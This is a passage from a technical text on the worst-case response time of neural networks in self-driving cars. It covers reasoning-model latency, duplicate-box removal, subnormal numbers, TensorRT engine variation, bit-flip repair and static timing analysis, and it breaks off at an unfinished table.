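A fixed limit on the number of rounds guarantees a maximum response time. With at most 40 rounds, the example takes no more than 20 ms. But at *q* = 0.9, about 1.5% of the original error remains after 40 rounds, instead of the intended 0.1%. An engineer who sets such a limit has to show that the unfinished answer is still good enough.

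The last stage of NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 takes a number of steps that is fixed in advance. It begins with random numbers and gradually turns them into a planned path for the car, a method called flow matching. At every step, a network calculates the direction in which the numbers should move. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Alpamayo-R1*, use ten steps by default, but they found that five steps, which take 8.75 ms, gave nearly the same driving quality. Because the number of steps is fixed, a difficult scene may make the path less accurate but doesn't delay it.

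In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) cut the work further in a later version, Alpamayo 1.5. They noticed that the calculated direction changes a lot in the first and last steps but very little in between, so they reuse earlier results for four of the eight steps. This shortens the stage from 114 to 48 ms. They chose which steps to skip in advance, so the number of calculations is still the same for every input.

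### Candidate boxes

A detection network often proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It first discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold and sorts the rest by confidence. It then keeps the most confident box, deletes those that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next most confident remaining box until it has gone through them all. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

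If no box overlaps another enough for deletion, *n* boxes require *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Some programs for graphics processors calculate all these pairs anyway, because the chip can work on many of them at once. For the invented car, suppose that the layers take 30 ms and each comparison takes 5 nanoseconds. The execution time is then

*T* = 30 ms + 5 ns × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With 500 boxes there are 124,750 pairs, which take 0.6 ms, and the total is 30.6 ms. The engineers then retrain the network to miss fewer pedestrians, which raises the number of boxes that pass the confidence threshold to 3,000. These form about 4.5 million pairs, which take 22.5 ms, so the total rises to 52.5 ms. The network now exceeds its 50 ms deadline, although its layers still take 30 ms. The largest number of boxes that fits within the deadline is 2,828.

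The distribution of boxes across object classes also affects the running time, since many detectors compare only boxes of the same class. If the 3,000 boxes were divided evenly among ten classes, there would be about 450,000 pairs and the total would be only 32.2 ms. *BlitzNet* (2017) reports that, in practice, duplicate removal sometimes became the slowest part of inference because one class produced very many boxes. Adding proposals for small objects slowed the detector more than raising the image resolution did, and the remedy was to keep only the 400 highest-scoring boxes per class.

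In *SSD* (2015), an early account of a fast detector, this step took about 1.7 ms per image with 20 object classes on a desktop graphics card. That was close to the 2.4 ms spent on all the layers that the design added to its base network. The step was short partly because a confidence threshold of 0.01 filtered out most boxes, so the time depended on the confidence values that the network produced.

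*DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) measured how the two thresholds affect the removal time. The step takes longer with a lower confidence threshold, because more boxes enter it, and with a higher IoU threshold, because each round deletes fewer boxes and leaves more for the next. The detector YOLOv8 was most accurate with a confidence threshold of only 0.001, which lengthened the removal time. A team that tunes the thresholds for accuracy can therefore slow the detector down without retraining it.

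According to the same paper, developers of the YOLO family usually publish speeds that exclude this step. For the invented car, such a figure would be 30 ms both before and after retraining, because the extra 22 ms comes after the measurement stops.

Even a complete measurement can miss the growth if the test images contain few objects. According to *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which studies attacks that slow detectors down, the time grows quadratically only once the number of boxes exceeds a threshold. The paper also notes that the program has to move data between the graphics processor and the main processor for every candidate box. The 5 ns per pair in the example does not include this transfer time, so a real system may reach its deadline with fewer boxes.

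### Reasoning before acting

Some recent driving and robot models write a short text about the situation before they decide what to do. They belong to the vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model normally produces them one at a time, since each depends on the ones before. If the action has to wait for the text, the execution time is

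*T* = *T*₀ + *n* × *t*,

where *T*₀ is the time for everything else, *n* the number of tokens and *t* the time per token.

Wang and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 ms: 3.4 ms to process the images, 16.5 ms to read them into the language model, 70 ms to write 40 tokens of reasoning, and 8.75 ms to calculate the path. Without the reasoning, the model takes 29 ms. With the reasoning, but with the path written as 127 tokens instead of calculated by flow matching, it takes 312 ms.

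The paper compares the 99 ms with a typical real-time requirement of 100 ms. Each token takes 1.75 ms, so the 41st would push the total past that limit. Wang and colleagues also drove a test vehicle with the model on city streets, but they present the 99 ms as a benchmark on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics processor, not as a measurement from the vehicle.

The versions that NVIDIA released publicly are much slower in other groups' tests. Li and colleagues timed two of them on a graphics processor of the same family, and also timed Alpamayo 1.5 on a Jetson Thor, a computer for use inside machines. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer.

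| Timed by | Model | Hardware | Time for one path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpamayo-R1 | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 99 ms |
| Li and colleagues | Alpamayo 1 | RTX PRO 6000 | 704 ms |
| Li and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 717 ms |
| Li and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Jetson Thor | 3,770 ms |
| Jeon and colleagues | Alpamayo 1 | DGX Spark | about 4,000 ms |

The length of the text does not explain the gap between 99 and 717 ms. Alpamayo 1.5 generates only about 16 tokens, but they take 272 ms, or about 17 ms each, ten times as long as in NVIDIA's benchmark. The model's size may be part of the reason. The released version has 10 billion weights, but the table that lists the 99 ms omits the size of the model Wang and colleagues timed. The released version also uses four cameras, whereas most experiments in the Alpamayo-R1 paper use two. Anyone who installs the released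 model therefore cannot safely assume it will take 99 ms.

None of these models would meet the invented car's 50 ms deadline while reasoning, but they do a different job from an emergency brake. Alpamayo plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds, and the car can follow the old path while the model calculates a new one. But the old path doesn't account for an obstacle that has just appeared. Jeon and colleagues consider 4 seconds impractical for real-time use and note that designers often combine such a model with a lighter, faster one.

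The reasoning seems to improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Wang and colleagues found that the car left the road in 11% of cases with reasoning and 17% without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the uncertainty was two to three percentage points, so that difference may be due to chance. Whether the improvement justifies 70 ms of extra delay depends on the situation. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 1.4 m in that time.

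Raising the number of alternative paths in a network's settings can also lengthen the computation considerably. Alpamayo 1 normally writes a separate text for each path, and Jeon and colleagues found that six paths took 13.3 seconds on their computer. When they let all six share one text and made the path calculation more efficient, the time fell to 4.1 seconds and the paths were about as varied as before.

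The other is less obvious and comes from speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together. In Li and colleagues' system, the draft model proposes eight tokens at a time, and the large model accepts 5.6 of them on average. With this and their other improvements, Alpamayo 1.5 takes 151 ms on the workstation processor but still takes 944 ms on the Jetson Thor.

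The speedup depends on how well the two models agree. At an average of 5.6 tokens per round, writing 16 tokens takes about three rounds, and since the writing takes 58 ms, each round takes roughly 20 ms. If the large model rejected almost every drafted token and gained only one token per round, it would need 16 rounds, or about 320 ms, nearly twice the 171 ms that writing took on the same software without a draft model. Complete disagreement is unlikely, but retraining the large model without retraining the draft model could reduce agreement and slow the writing, even if the text gets no longer.

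### Limiting the length of the reasoning

The simplest limit is a maximum number of tokens. Alpamayo 1's default maximum is 256, but Jeon and colleagues saw it generate only 11 to 20. At the 10.12 tokens per second they measured, 20 tokens take 2 seconds and 256 take 25. Even at the speed in NVIDIA's benchmark, 256 tokens would raise the total time from 99 to 477 ms. The default therefore guarantees a limit on the time, but one far too high to be useful. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a lower maximum would guarantee a shorter time, but they kept the default because cutting the text short might weaken the model's reasoning.

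If the limit is low, a model can also use it up on preliminary remarks and stop before giving the answer, as *Fewer Tokens, More Answers* (2026) describes for models that answer questions about driving scenes. The program then finishes on time but without a usable output, which is still a time-out failure. Alpamayo is less exposed to this because a separate stage calculates the path after the text ends, whether or not the text is complete. If the text is incomplete, though, the path may be based on incomplete reasoning.

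A model can also be designed to produce shorter text. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) replaces sentences with two to six special tokens, each of which stands for a driving intention. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 15 to 20 tokens as the usual length of a driving model's reasoning. At the speed of the unmodified Alpamayo 1.5, six tokens would take about 106 ms instead of 272 ms. The drawback is that a person has less explanation to read afterwards.

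*TacitVLA* (2026) removes the wait for written reasoning. The model still learns to reason in words, but the part that chooses the action does not read the text written for the current decision. In long tasks where the robot has to remember what it has done, the model can write the text while the robot is moving and consult it later. In tests on robot manipulation and driving, it performed as well as a version that waited for its reasoning, and it cut latency by a factor of up to 3.4. Longer text no longer adds directly to the response time, though a very long text could still keep the processor busy when the next decision is due.

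Other models reason at length only when the scene seems to require it. *BLUE* (2026) describes two of them. AutoVLA is trained to reason less in simple situations, and AdaThinkDrive has one mode with reasoning and one without. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, reports that the slower path of such systems takes about 100 to 300 ms. It argues that most images do not need deep reasoning, but that hidden hazards or unclear junctions may.

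The arithmetic is the same as for early exits. If a model took 29 ms without reasoning and 99 ms with it, as in NVIDIA's benchmark, and reasoned about one image in ten, the mean would be 36 ms. If retraining made it reason about every second image, the mean would rise to 64 ms, but the maximum would still be 99 ms. The choice between the two modes can also be wrong, so the survey recommends that developers test how reliably a system triggers its reasoning. A model that reasons about a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road takes an extra 70 ms when the car most needs a fast response.

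## Internal changes that make the same computation slower

A network can also become slower without any change to its layers or its nominal operation count, which is calculated from the layer sizes. New weights or a new compiled engine can make individual operations slower or increase the time spent waiting for data from memory.

### Subnormal numbers

Computers store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which consist of a string of binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale, as in scientific notation. The processor normally chooses the exponent so that the first digit is 1. But the exponent has a lower limit, so the smallest positive number that can start with a 1 in the 32-bit format is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, have leading zeros and are called subnormal. As *Representation range needs for 16-bit neural network training*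 (2021) explains, subnormal numbers let a result shrink gradually towards zero instead of dropping there at once, but they have fewer significant digits.

Chip designers build arithmetic circuits for numbers that start with a 1. To use a subnormal number, the processor has to shift its digits into the usual position and back, and some processors do this with a slow internal routine. If 2% of a network's operations took 50 times as long, the total time would nearly double, to 0.98 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 times the original. *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (2020) gives a slowdown of up to 100 times for computing in general, which would nearly triple the total. A network that spends much of its time waiting for memory would slow down less. NVIDIA's GPUs generally handle subnormal numbers at full speed, so the risk is mainly to networks, or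 single steps of a network, that run on an ordinary processor (CPU).

Weight decay, a common training method, can make weights subnormal. It multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so unused weights shrink toward zero. With a factor of 0.999, an unused weight of 0.01 becomes subnormal after about 83,000 steps. It never reaches zero, because once it has shrunk to about 500 times the smallest storable number, rounding cancels each further reduction of 0.1%. Continuing to train an old network can therefore make it slower on a CPU without changing its accuracy.

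Activations, the numbers passed between layers, can shrink in the same way. Suppose a network stores information about earlier images in a value and keeps half of that value each time a new image arrives. If the value is 1 when its input signal disappears, it becomes subnormal after 127 images and zero after 150. At 20 images per second, the slowdown starts more than six seconds after the signal disappears and lasts about one second, so a test with single images would never reveal it.

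Many processors have a setting that flushes subnormal numbers to zero. In the 32-bit format, this changes a value by less than 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which is negligible next to typical activations. Flushing is riskier in the 16-bit format FP16, where numbers smaller in magnitude than about 0.00006 are subnormal. A thousand inputs of size 1 with weights of 0.00005 contribute 0.05 to a result, and flushing those weights would remove all of it. Compiler options for fast arithmetic often switch flushing on, so the same weights can slow down one build but not another.

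### Lost zeros

Developers often set a network's smallest weights to zero, a step called pruning. This saves time only on chips or in programs that skip zeros. If 80% of the weights are zero, such a chip carries out only 20% of the multiplications.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new examples, can undo this. It adjusts every weight that affects the result, including the zeros, unless the developers reset the pruned weights to zero after each step. If the share of zeros falls from 80% to 50%, the chip has to do 2.5 times as many multiplications. If these multiplications originally took 16 of the 30 ms that the invented car's network needs, they would now take 40 ms, and the total would rise to 54 ms, above the 50 ms deadline.

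On NVIDIA's chips, a layer can lose the speedup from sparsity suddenly. A developer guide for NVIDIA's in-car computers describes faster routines for networks trained with structured sparsity, which requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights. These routines can at most double a layer's speed. Even a layer with 80% of its weights at zero would not qualify if the zeros were in random positions, because about 2.7% of the groups would have fewer than two. Fine-tuning that disturbs only a few groups can therefore make the whole layer run on the slower, ordinary routine.

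Some chips also skip zeros among the activations, which makes even a network with fixed layers input-dependent.

### Slower memory, number formats and runtimes

A network also slows down when its weights no longer fit into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. For example, three million weights take up 3 MB as 8-bit numbers and fit into 4 MB of fast memory. As 16-bit numbers they take up 6 MB, so the chip has to fetch at least some of them from main memory for every image, even though the number of multiplications is the same. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) argues that one part of some image segmentation networks is limited by memory bandwidth on small GPUs.

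The number format also affects the speed of the arithmetic. Shafi, Pandit and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with TensorRT for the Jetson Xavier AGX, a board for use inside machines, and timed them in three formats (*Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*).

| Network | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.90 ms | 1.70 ms | 1.34 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 8.82 ms | 3.47 ms | 2.32 ms |
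| Inception v3 | 13.80 ms | 5.16 ms | 3.42 ms |

ResNet-50 takes 3.8 times as long with 32-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. Its compiled file grows from 26.5 to 113.4 MB, but reading the extra data once at the board's memory speed of 137 GB per second takes only about 0.6 ms of the 6.5 ms difference. Most of the rest is probably due to Tensor Cores, units in NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply blocks of low-precision numbers very quickly.

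A single layer that falls back to a slower format can cause an overrun. If a layer takes 20% of the network's running time in 8-bit form and slows by a factor of 3.8, the whole network takes 56% longer. The chip may also have to convert the numbers before and after that layer.

A fallback can happen because the compiler has no routine for the requested format. Older versions of TensorRT could also choose between permitted formats. Since version 11.0, according to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, the model has to specify the format of every set of numbers, and the compiler follows it. This makes the result more predictable, but the compiler now carries mistakes in the model file into the engine. For example, if the export software labels a layer as 32-bit by mistake, the layer runs in 32-bit form.

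A lower-precision format can also speed up a network less than expected. NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance* recommends layer widths in multiples of 8 for 16-bit numbers and 32 for 8-bit numbers, and TensorRT pads other widths when it uses Tensor Cores. For example, a layer with 40 channels needs no padding in 16-bit form but is padded to 64 channels in 8-bit form.

The largest slowdown occurs when the whole network falls back to another runtime (the software that executes it). Some programs do this automatically if the compiled engine fails to load, so engineers have to check for it. In *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), the classifier ResNet-152 took 2.28 ms with TensorRT and 285.5 ms with ONNX Runtime, a general-purpose runtime, on the same hardware. The paper attributes this 125-fold difference to TensorRT merging layers and using routines specific to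 the chip. But *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) found a similar factor with ONNX Runtime on the CPU (171 ms against 1.2 ms), so the ResNet-152 test may also have run on the CPU without anybody noticing.

### Rebuilding the compiled engine

Two TensorRT engines built from the same model on the same board can run at different speeds. While building an engine, TensorRT times several routines on the chip for each layer and keeps the fastest. NVIDIA explains that when two routines are almost equally fast, random disturbances in the timing can decide which one TensorRT picks.

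For *Demystifying TensorRT* (2021), Shafi, Rai and colleagues built three engines for each of 13 networks on a Xavier AGX. They fixed the GPU's clock and averaged ten runs per engine. In five networks, the slowest engine took at least 14% longer than the fastest. ResNet-18 varied most; its engines took 13.9, 9.2 and 9.0 ms. In the other eight, the difference was below 9%, and in four of these it was below 1%. The engines used different routines. In the classifier Inception-v4, for example, one routine ran nine times per inference in the first engine, eight in the second and six in the third.

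However, these times include profiling overhead and the time taken to copy the engine into GPU memory, which a real system would normally do only once, at start-up. On the smaller Xavier NX board, copying accounted for about 9 of ResNet-18's 12.7 ms. Part of the variation between the three ResNet-18 engines may therefore come from profiling or copying rather than inference. The study also found that a more powerful board doesn't necessarily give a larger safety margin. Without the profiler, and using an engine built on the board being tested, a pedestrian detector took 33.1 ms on the AGX and 29.8 ms on the weaker NX.

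The later audit by Shafi, Pandit and colleagues covered ten networks and three compilers, including TensorRT. The table gives some of its TensorRT results on the AGX.

| Network | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 3 | Slowest against fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 4.03 ms | 4.09 ms | 4.16 ms | +3% |
| GoogLeNet | 16.97 ms | 18.79 ms | 19.36 ms | +14% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.93 ms | 5.34 ms | 6.21 ms | +58% |
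| RetinaNet | 9.13 ms | 12.22 ms | 14.65 ms | +60% |

Rebuilding may not be the only cause of these large differences. In nine of the ten networks, the second engine was slower than the first and the third slower still. If the order were random, this would happen less than once in a million times. The board could change its clock speed during these tests, so it may have slowed down as it warmed up. Fixing the clock at 1,033 MHz cut ResNet-18's time from 3.93 to 2.75 ms.

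Near-ties between routines can't easily explain a difference of 60% either. In the audit's example, one build timed the two leading routines for a layer at 0.0427 and 0.0426, so it hardly matters which one the compiler picks. For a larger loss, the compiler would have to misjudge a slower routine, or a routine would have to run slower inside the network than in the compiler's test. Misjudgements are possible. *KernelBrain* (2026), which describes a system that searches for faster GPU routines, found that the slowest 1% of runs took up to 25% longer than the median, enough to change the order of close candidates.

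Another test in the audit provides the best evidence that the choice of routines matters. The team saved the list of routines from one build and made the compiler reuse it. The three engines for each network then differed by less than 0.3%. Reusing the list would not have stopped the board from warming up, but the team may have run this test under steadier conditions.

The audit's times for the other two compilers are less credible. It gives 0.228 ms for the classifier VGG-16 with AutoScheduler. VGG-16 needs about 15.5 billion multiply-accumulates, so finishing in that time would require more than ten times the peak speed of the board's GPU. The timer may have stopped after the CPU handed the work to the GPU but before the GPU finished it.

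Users report smaller differences. In *Run to run variation with TensorRT*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the speed of a single engine varied by less than 1%, but rebuilding the engine changed its speed by up to 3%. In *Two TRT compiled engines that were generated from the same Onnx model*, another user, orong13, profiled two engines layer by layer and traced the whole slowdown to one convolutional layer. These are single cases, but near-ties could plausibly cause a 3% difference. The 60% difference in the audit probably has several causes.

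Other work on the GPU during the build can also distort the compiler's timings and lead to a poor engine, according to NVIDIA's guide, quoted in *TensorRT Builder timing cache*. Building on an idle GPU can cause problems too, because the routine that is fastest with the whole chip to itself may not be fastest when it has to share. NVIDIA suggests giving the compiler only part of the GPU during the build, such as half, but warns that this usually favours the number of inferences per second over the delay of each one. This makes it a poor choice for an emergency brake, where the delay matters more.

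A device can rebuild its engines without anyone asking it to. In *Tensor-RT rejects engine cache pre-built on same device type*, a 2025 forum thread, a user reports that a device rebuilt up to 17 of its 18 engine files at start-up, although its hardware and software matched those used to build them originally. The device was then no longer running the engines that the team had timed.

TensorRT now has an editable timing cache, a file that records the chosen routines so that later builds can reuse them. The cache makes rebuilds more repeatable, but it keeps poor choices as well as good ones, and each new engine still needs its own timing test.

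### Flipped bits and recovery

Heat, electrical interference and cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. If the bit belongs to a weight, a network with fixed layers computes with a wrong number but does the same amount of work. An input-dependent network may slow down, for example because the wrong weight raises the confidence of thousands of candidate boxes. A flip in an instruction or a loop counter can make the program repeat a step many times, or hang and never produce an output.

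Research on such faults has concentrated on wrong answers. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review of 220 articles, sorts the effects of faults into five groups, none of which is a delay: corrupted memory elements, weights, data values, neuron outputs and layer outputs.

Repairing a fault also takes time, so even a perfect repair can make a network miss its deadline. Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, compared five ways of protecting a network's weights. They ran ResNet classifiers on a Jetson Nano, a small board with 4 GB of memory, and fed them four small pictures per second. In one test they flipped bits at five random moments during a run of 50 pictures. In another they varied the rate of flipped bits from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 and counted how many outputs arrived on time, whether or not they were correct. They averaged the results of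 both tests over ten trials.

| Scheme | Protection | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy (TMR) | Three identical copies and a majority vote | Consistently met |
| Detection and recovery only (DRO) | Compares copies of the weights and replaces damaged ones | Consistently met |
| Ensemble (EFT) | Three different networks, no repair | Consistently met, but accuracy fell as flips accumulated |
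| Checksum and reload (CBR) | Finds damaged layers by checksum and reloads them from disk | Some missed |
| NAPER | Two differently trained networks, repair in spare time | Consistently met |

Reloading from disk was the only method that missed deadlines, because it stopped the network until the repair was complete. The test provides little evidence about whether NAPER meets deadlines more reliably than triple redundancy. The team set the deadline at the longest time they had observed for triple redundancy, so triple redundancy was almost certain to meet it.

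NAPER was about 40% faster than triple redundancy, with and without faults. For each layer, it stores the sum of the two networks' weights. If the weights no longer add up to that sum, a bit has flipped, and a checksum shows which network is damaged. The program can then recover the lost weights by subtracting the healthy network's weights from the sum. Checking takes one comparison per layer, while triple redundancy takes two. The saving matters because checking happens for every picture and took up to 20 times as long as repair.

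A designer can use the saved time for a larger network. With a 200 ms deadline, an unprotected ResNet reached nearly 75% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. NAPER reached about 74% and triple redundancy about 67%.

The scheduler starts a network only if its longest observed checking and inference times together fit into the time left. Suppose checking takes 4 ms and inference 20 ms for each of two networks. With 50 ms left, both can run, and the program averages their answers. With 30 ms left, only one can run. When one network is damaged, the program uses only the other's answer, and the repair happens later, when there is time before the next picture.

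Rajagede and colleagues intend their method for soft deadlines, because their worst-case times come from observation, not analysis. It cannot repair a layer if both networks have a flipped bit in that layer. It also protects only the weights, so a fault that makes the program hang would still cause a time-out failure.

### Finding the cause of a slowdown

To separate internal from outside causes, the engineer times the old and new versions alone on the same chip at a fixed clock speed. Both must run on the same physical board, because *Snowflakes at the Edge* found differences in speed and power between Jetson AGX boards sold as identical. The memory has its own clock, which the engineer must also fix. When *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) lowered only the memory clock, from 3,199 to 2,133 MHz, the median delays of three TensorRT workloads rose by 8 to 21%. It also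 helps to mix runs of the two versions in random order, as *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* did in its tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, so that a board that warms up slows both versions equally.

The next step is to compare the two versions on the operations the chip actually carries out, the data it moves to and from main memory, its clock speed, and the load from other programs. The table shows the usual pattern for each cause.

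| Cause | Operations carried out | Memory traffic | Clock or load | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnormal numbers | Same | Same | Same | Flush them to zero and time again |
| Lost zeros | More | Often more | Same | Count the non-zero weights |
| Weights too large for fast memory | Same | More | Same | Lower the memory clock |
| Slower number format | Same | More | Same | Compare formats layer by layer |
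| Different routines | Same or slightly more | Same or more | Same | Rebuild with the old list of routines |
| Repair of flipped bits | More, in some runs only | More, in some runs only | Same | Check the recovery log |
| Heat or power limit | Same | Same | Lower clock | Fix the clock at the old speed |
| Another program | Same | Same for the network, more for the chip | Higher load | Run the network alone |

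The changes described in the previous section can also increase the number of operations, so the count has to include candidate boxes, tokens and repeated steps.

Lowering the memory clock shows how much a network's speed depends on memory, even without a tool that counts memory traffic. In the test just mentioned, the clock fell by a third, so a network limited entirely by memory would have taken 50% longer. MobileNetV2 took 9.9% longer, which suggests that memory limited it for about a fifth of the time.

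Subnormal numbers are harder to detect on a GPU than on a CPU. A CPU can record in a status register that a result was too small for the normal range, but *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) notes that NVIDIA's GPUs have no such mechanism. On those GPUs, the engineer has to inspect the values directly.

NVIDIA's TensorRT Engine Explorer displays an engine's layers with their measured times and can compare two versions of a network. Merged layers usually have a plus sign in their names, so an engineer can see whether layers that were merged in the old engine run separately in the new one.

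Suppose an update raises the execution time of the invented car's network from 30 to 38 ms. The difference remains when the engineer runs both versions alone at fixed clock speeds, so the cause is internal. The operation count and the number of candidate boxes are the same, but memory traffic has risen slightly. One convolutional layer now takes 11 ms instead of 3, while the other layer times are unchanged. This slowdown is close to the factor of 3.8 between 8-bit and 32-bit numbers in the ResNet-50 test, and the model file labels the layer as 32-bit. The engineer can fix this by correcting the label and rebuilding the engine with the old routines for the other layers.

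## Proving an upper bound by analysis

Timing a network shows how long the measured runs took, but a slower run may still be possible. Static timing analysis calculates an upper bound on the execution time without running the program, using its instructions and a model of the processor. In their 2008 survey, *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues require such a bound to be safe, meaning never below the true worst case. It should also be tight, meaning as close to the worst case as possible.

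No method can prove an upper bound on running time for every program, because it would also have to tell whether any given program ever stops, which is provably impossible. Programmers of real-time systems therefore write only programs that are certain to finish. Every loop has a maximum number of repetitions, and a function may call itself only to a fixed depth, if at all. A network with fixed layer sizes meets these conditions easily, because the designer has chosen how many inputs and outputs its loops run over.

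### From instructions to a bound

The analysis represents the program as a control-flow graph. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions that the processor can enter only at the first and leave only at the last. Arrows show which block can follow which. Hölscher, Heider and Chen (2026), in *LLTA*, describe three steps for deriving a bound from this graph. The analyser first finds how many times each part of the graph can run, which requires a limit on the number of iterations of every loop. It then calculates the longest time each block can take on the processor, and finally searches for the path with the longest total time.

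LLTA, an open-source analyser, takes loop limits from the compiler where it can. For all other loops, the programmer has to write the limit into the source code. LLTA cannot compute a bound if any limit is missing, and the program may run longer than the bound if a limit is set too low.

Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row already produce more than a million paths, so analysers usually avoid listing them. They use *implicit path enumeration*, which counts how often each block runs. If *c*ᵢ is the longest time that block *i* can take and *x*ᵢ is the number of times it runs, the bound is the largest possible value of

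*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ.

The graph restricts the counts, and *A Unified Framework for Quantitative Cache Analysis* (2025) gives the constraints for a version that counts arrows instead of blocks. The program starts exactly once, and it leaves each block between the start and the end as often as it enters that block. Each time the program enters a loop, it can jump back to the loop's beginning only as often as the loop's limit allows. Since the counts are whole numbers and all the formulas are linear, the problem is an integer linear program, which standard software can solve.

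The example program calculates one output of the four-input dense layer from the first section. It has three blocks, and their times are invented.

| Block | Work | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Check whether any inputs remain | 3 cycles |
| B | Multiply one input by its weight and add the product to the sum | 8 cycles |
| C | Add the bias, replace a negative result with zero and store it | 10 cycles |

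The program starts at A. While inputs remain, it goes to B and back to A. When none are left, it goes to C and ends. C therefore runs once, and A runs once more than B, because the last check finds no input. The constraints are *x*C = 1, *x*A = *x*B + 1 and *x*B ≤ 4, and the total is

3(*x*B + 1) + 8*x*B + 10 = 13 + 11*x*B.

This is largest when *x*B = 4, so the bound is 57 cycles. Without the limit on *x*B, the total could grow forever.

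An analyser can sometimes derive the limit from the values a variable can take. *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023) gives the example of a loop of the same shape that repeats while a counter is below 5. The counter cannot start below zero, so the check runs at most six times.

In a program without loops, the linear program finds the longest path through the graph, as *How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory* (2014) points out. That path may be one that no input can take, because the graph shows which blocks can follow each other but not under what conditions. Suppose a program spends 6 ms removing noise from dark images and, later, 5 ms removing glare from bright ones. No image needs both, but the solver adds 11 ms to the bound. The analyst can correct this by adding a constraint that allows only one of the two blocks to run.

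### Caches and timing anomalies

How long a block takes to run depends on what the processor did before. Most processors have a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used instructions and data. If the processor finds what it needs there (a hit), it continues at once; otherwise (a miss), it waits for main memory. An analyser can count an access as a hit only if the contents are certain to be in the cache on every path that leads to that point.

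Suppose fetching block B's instructions from main memory takes 20 extra cycles. The instructions may be missing from the cache when B first runs, but they are there for the other three runs. If the analyser uses one description of the cache for all four runs, it has to add 20 cycles to each, and the bound rises from 57 to 137 cycles. If it treats the first run separately, the bound is 77 cycles. Hölscher and colleagues describe this separation as common practice. Treating every run separately would be more precise still, but the analysis would take longer.

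When the analyser cannot determine whether a memory access will hit or miss the cache, assuming a miss is unsafe on many processors, because a miss can make the program as a whole faster. Wilhelm and colleagues call such effects timing anomalies and give the Motorola ColdFire 5307 as an example. When this processor reaches a branch, it predicts which way the program will go and fetches instructions in advance. A wrong prediction fills the cache with useless instructions and pushes out useful ones. If a miss just before the branch keeps the processor busy until the branch condition is known, there is no time for a wrong prediction. To use invented numbers, if the miss adds 10 cycles and the wrong prediction adds 30, the program runs slower with the hit.

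Other anomalies arise when instructions compete for the same unit inside the processor. If one instruction finishes early, a less urgent one may occupy the unit just before an instruction that many others are waiting for, and so delay it.

On such processors, the analyser has to follow both outcomes of every uncertain access. Twenty uncertain accesses can lead to about a million combinations, although the analyser can merge some of them, which loosens the bound. Anomalies also mean that emptying the cache before a test run, a popular shortcut for provoking the worst case, may not produce the slowest run.

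Shared memory loosens bounds further. If four cores take turns using main memory and each turn lasts 50 nanoseconds, an access may wait 150 nanoseconds for its turn. The bound has to include this wait for every access, even if the other cores are usually idle. A program limited by memory access could then have a bound nearly four times its usual time.

Graphics processors combine several of these difficulties. Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025), in *MultiVic*, consider them unpredictable because of how they execute programs and interference in shared memory. An analyser would also need a detailed timing model of the chip, which is hard to obtain even for simple hardware. LLTA covers only two families of cheap microcontrollers, and Hölscher and colleagues still had to measure the instruction times and work out by experiment how the undocumented instruction caches behave. They do not claim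 that their models are correct, and they warn that an error in a model would affect every bound without being noticed. Most teams therefore cannot obtain a proven bound for the NVIDIA boards in the earlier sections.

### Why common libraries resist analysis

The usual software for neural networks prevents this analysis even on a predictable processor. TensorFlow Lite, a widely used library for small devices, is designed to run any network, so it decides while running which routine comes next and how often its loops repeat. An analyser that has only the program therefore cannot determine every order in which the routines can run or the maximum number of times each loop can repeat. Pearce, Yang and colleagues add in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) that TensorFlow Lite needs the Linux operating system and cleans up memory in the background.

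Their alternative, Keras2C, converts a network trained with the Keras library into a C program that can run only that network. The program has fixed loops and needs no operating system. Pearce and colleagues compared it with TensorFlow Lite on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a small general-purpose computer, in a million runs per network. The table shows results for the smallest and largest of their five networks.

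| Network | Software | Mean | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
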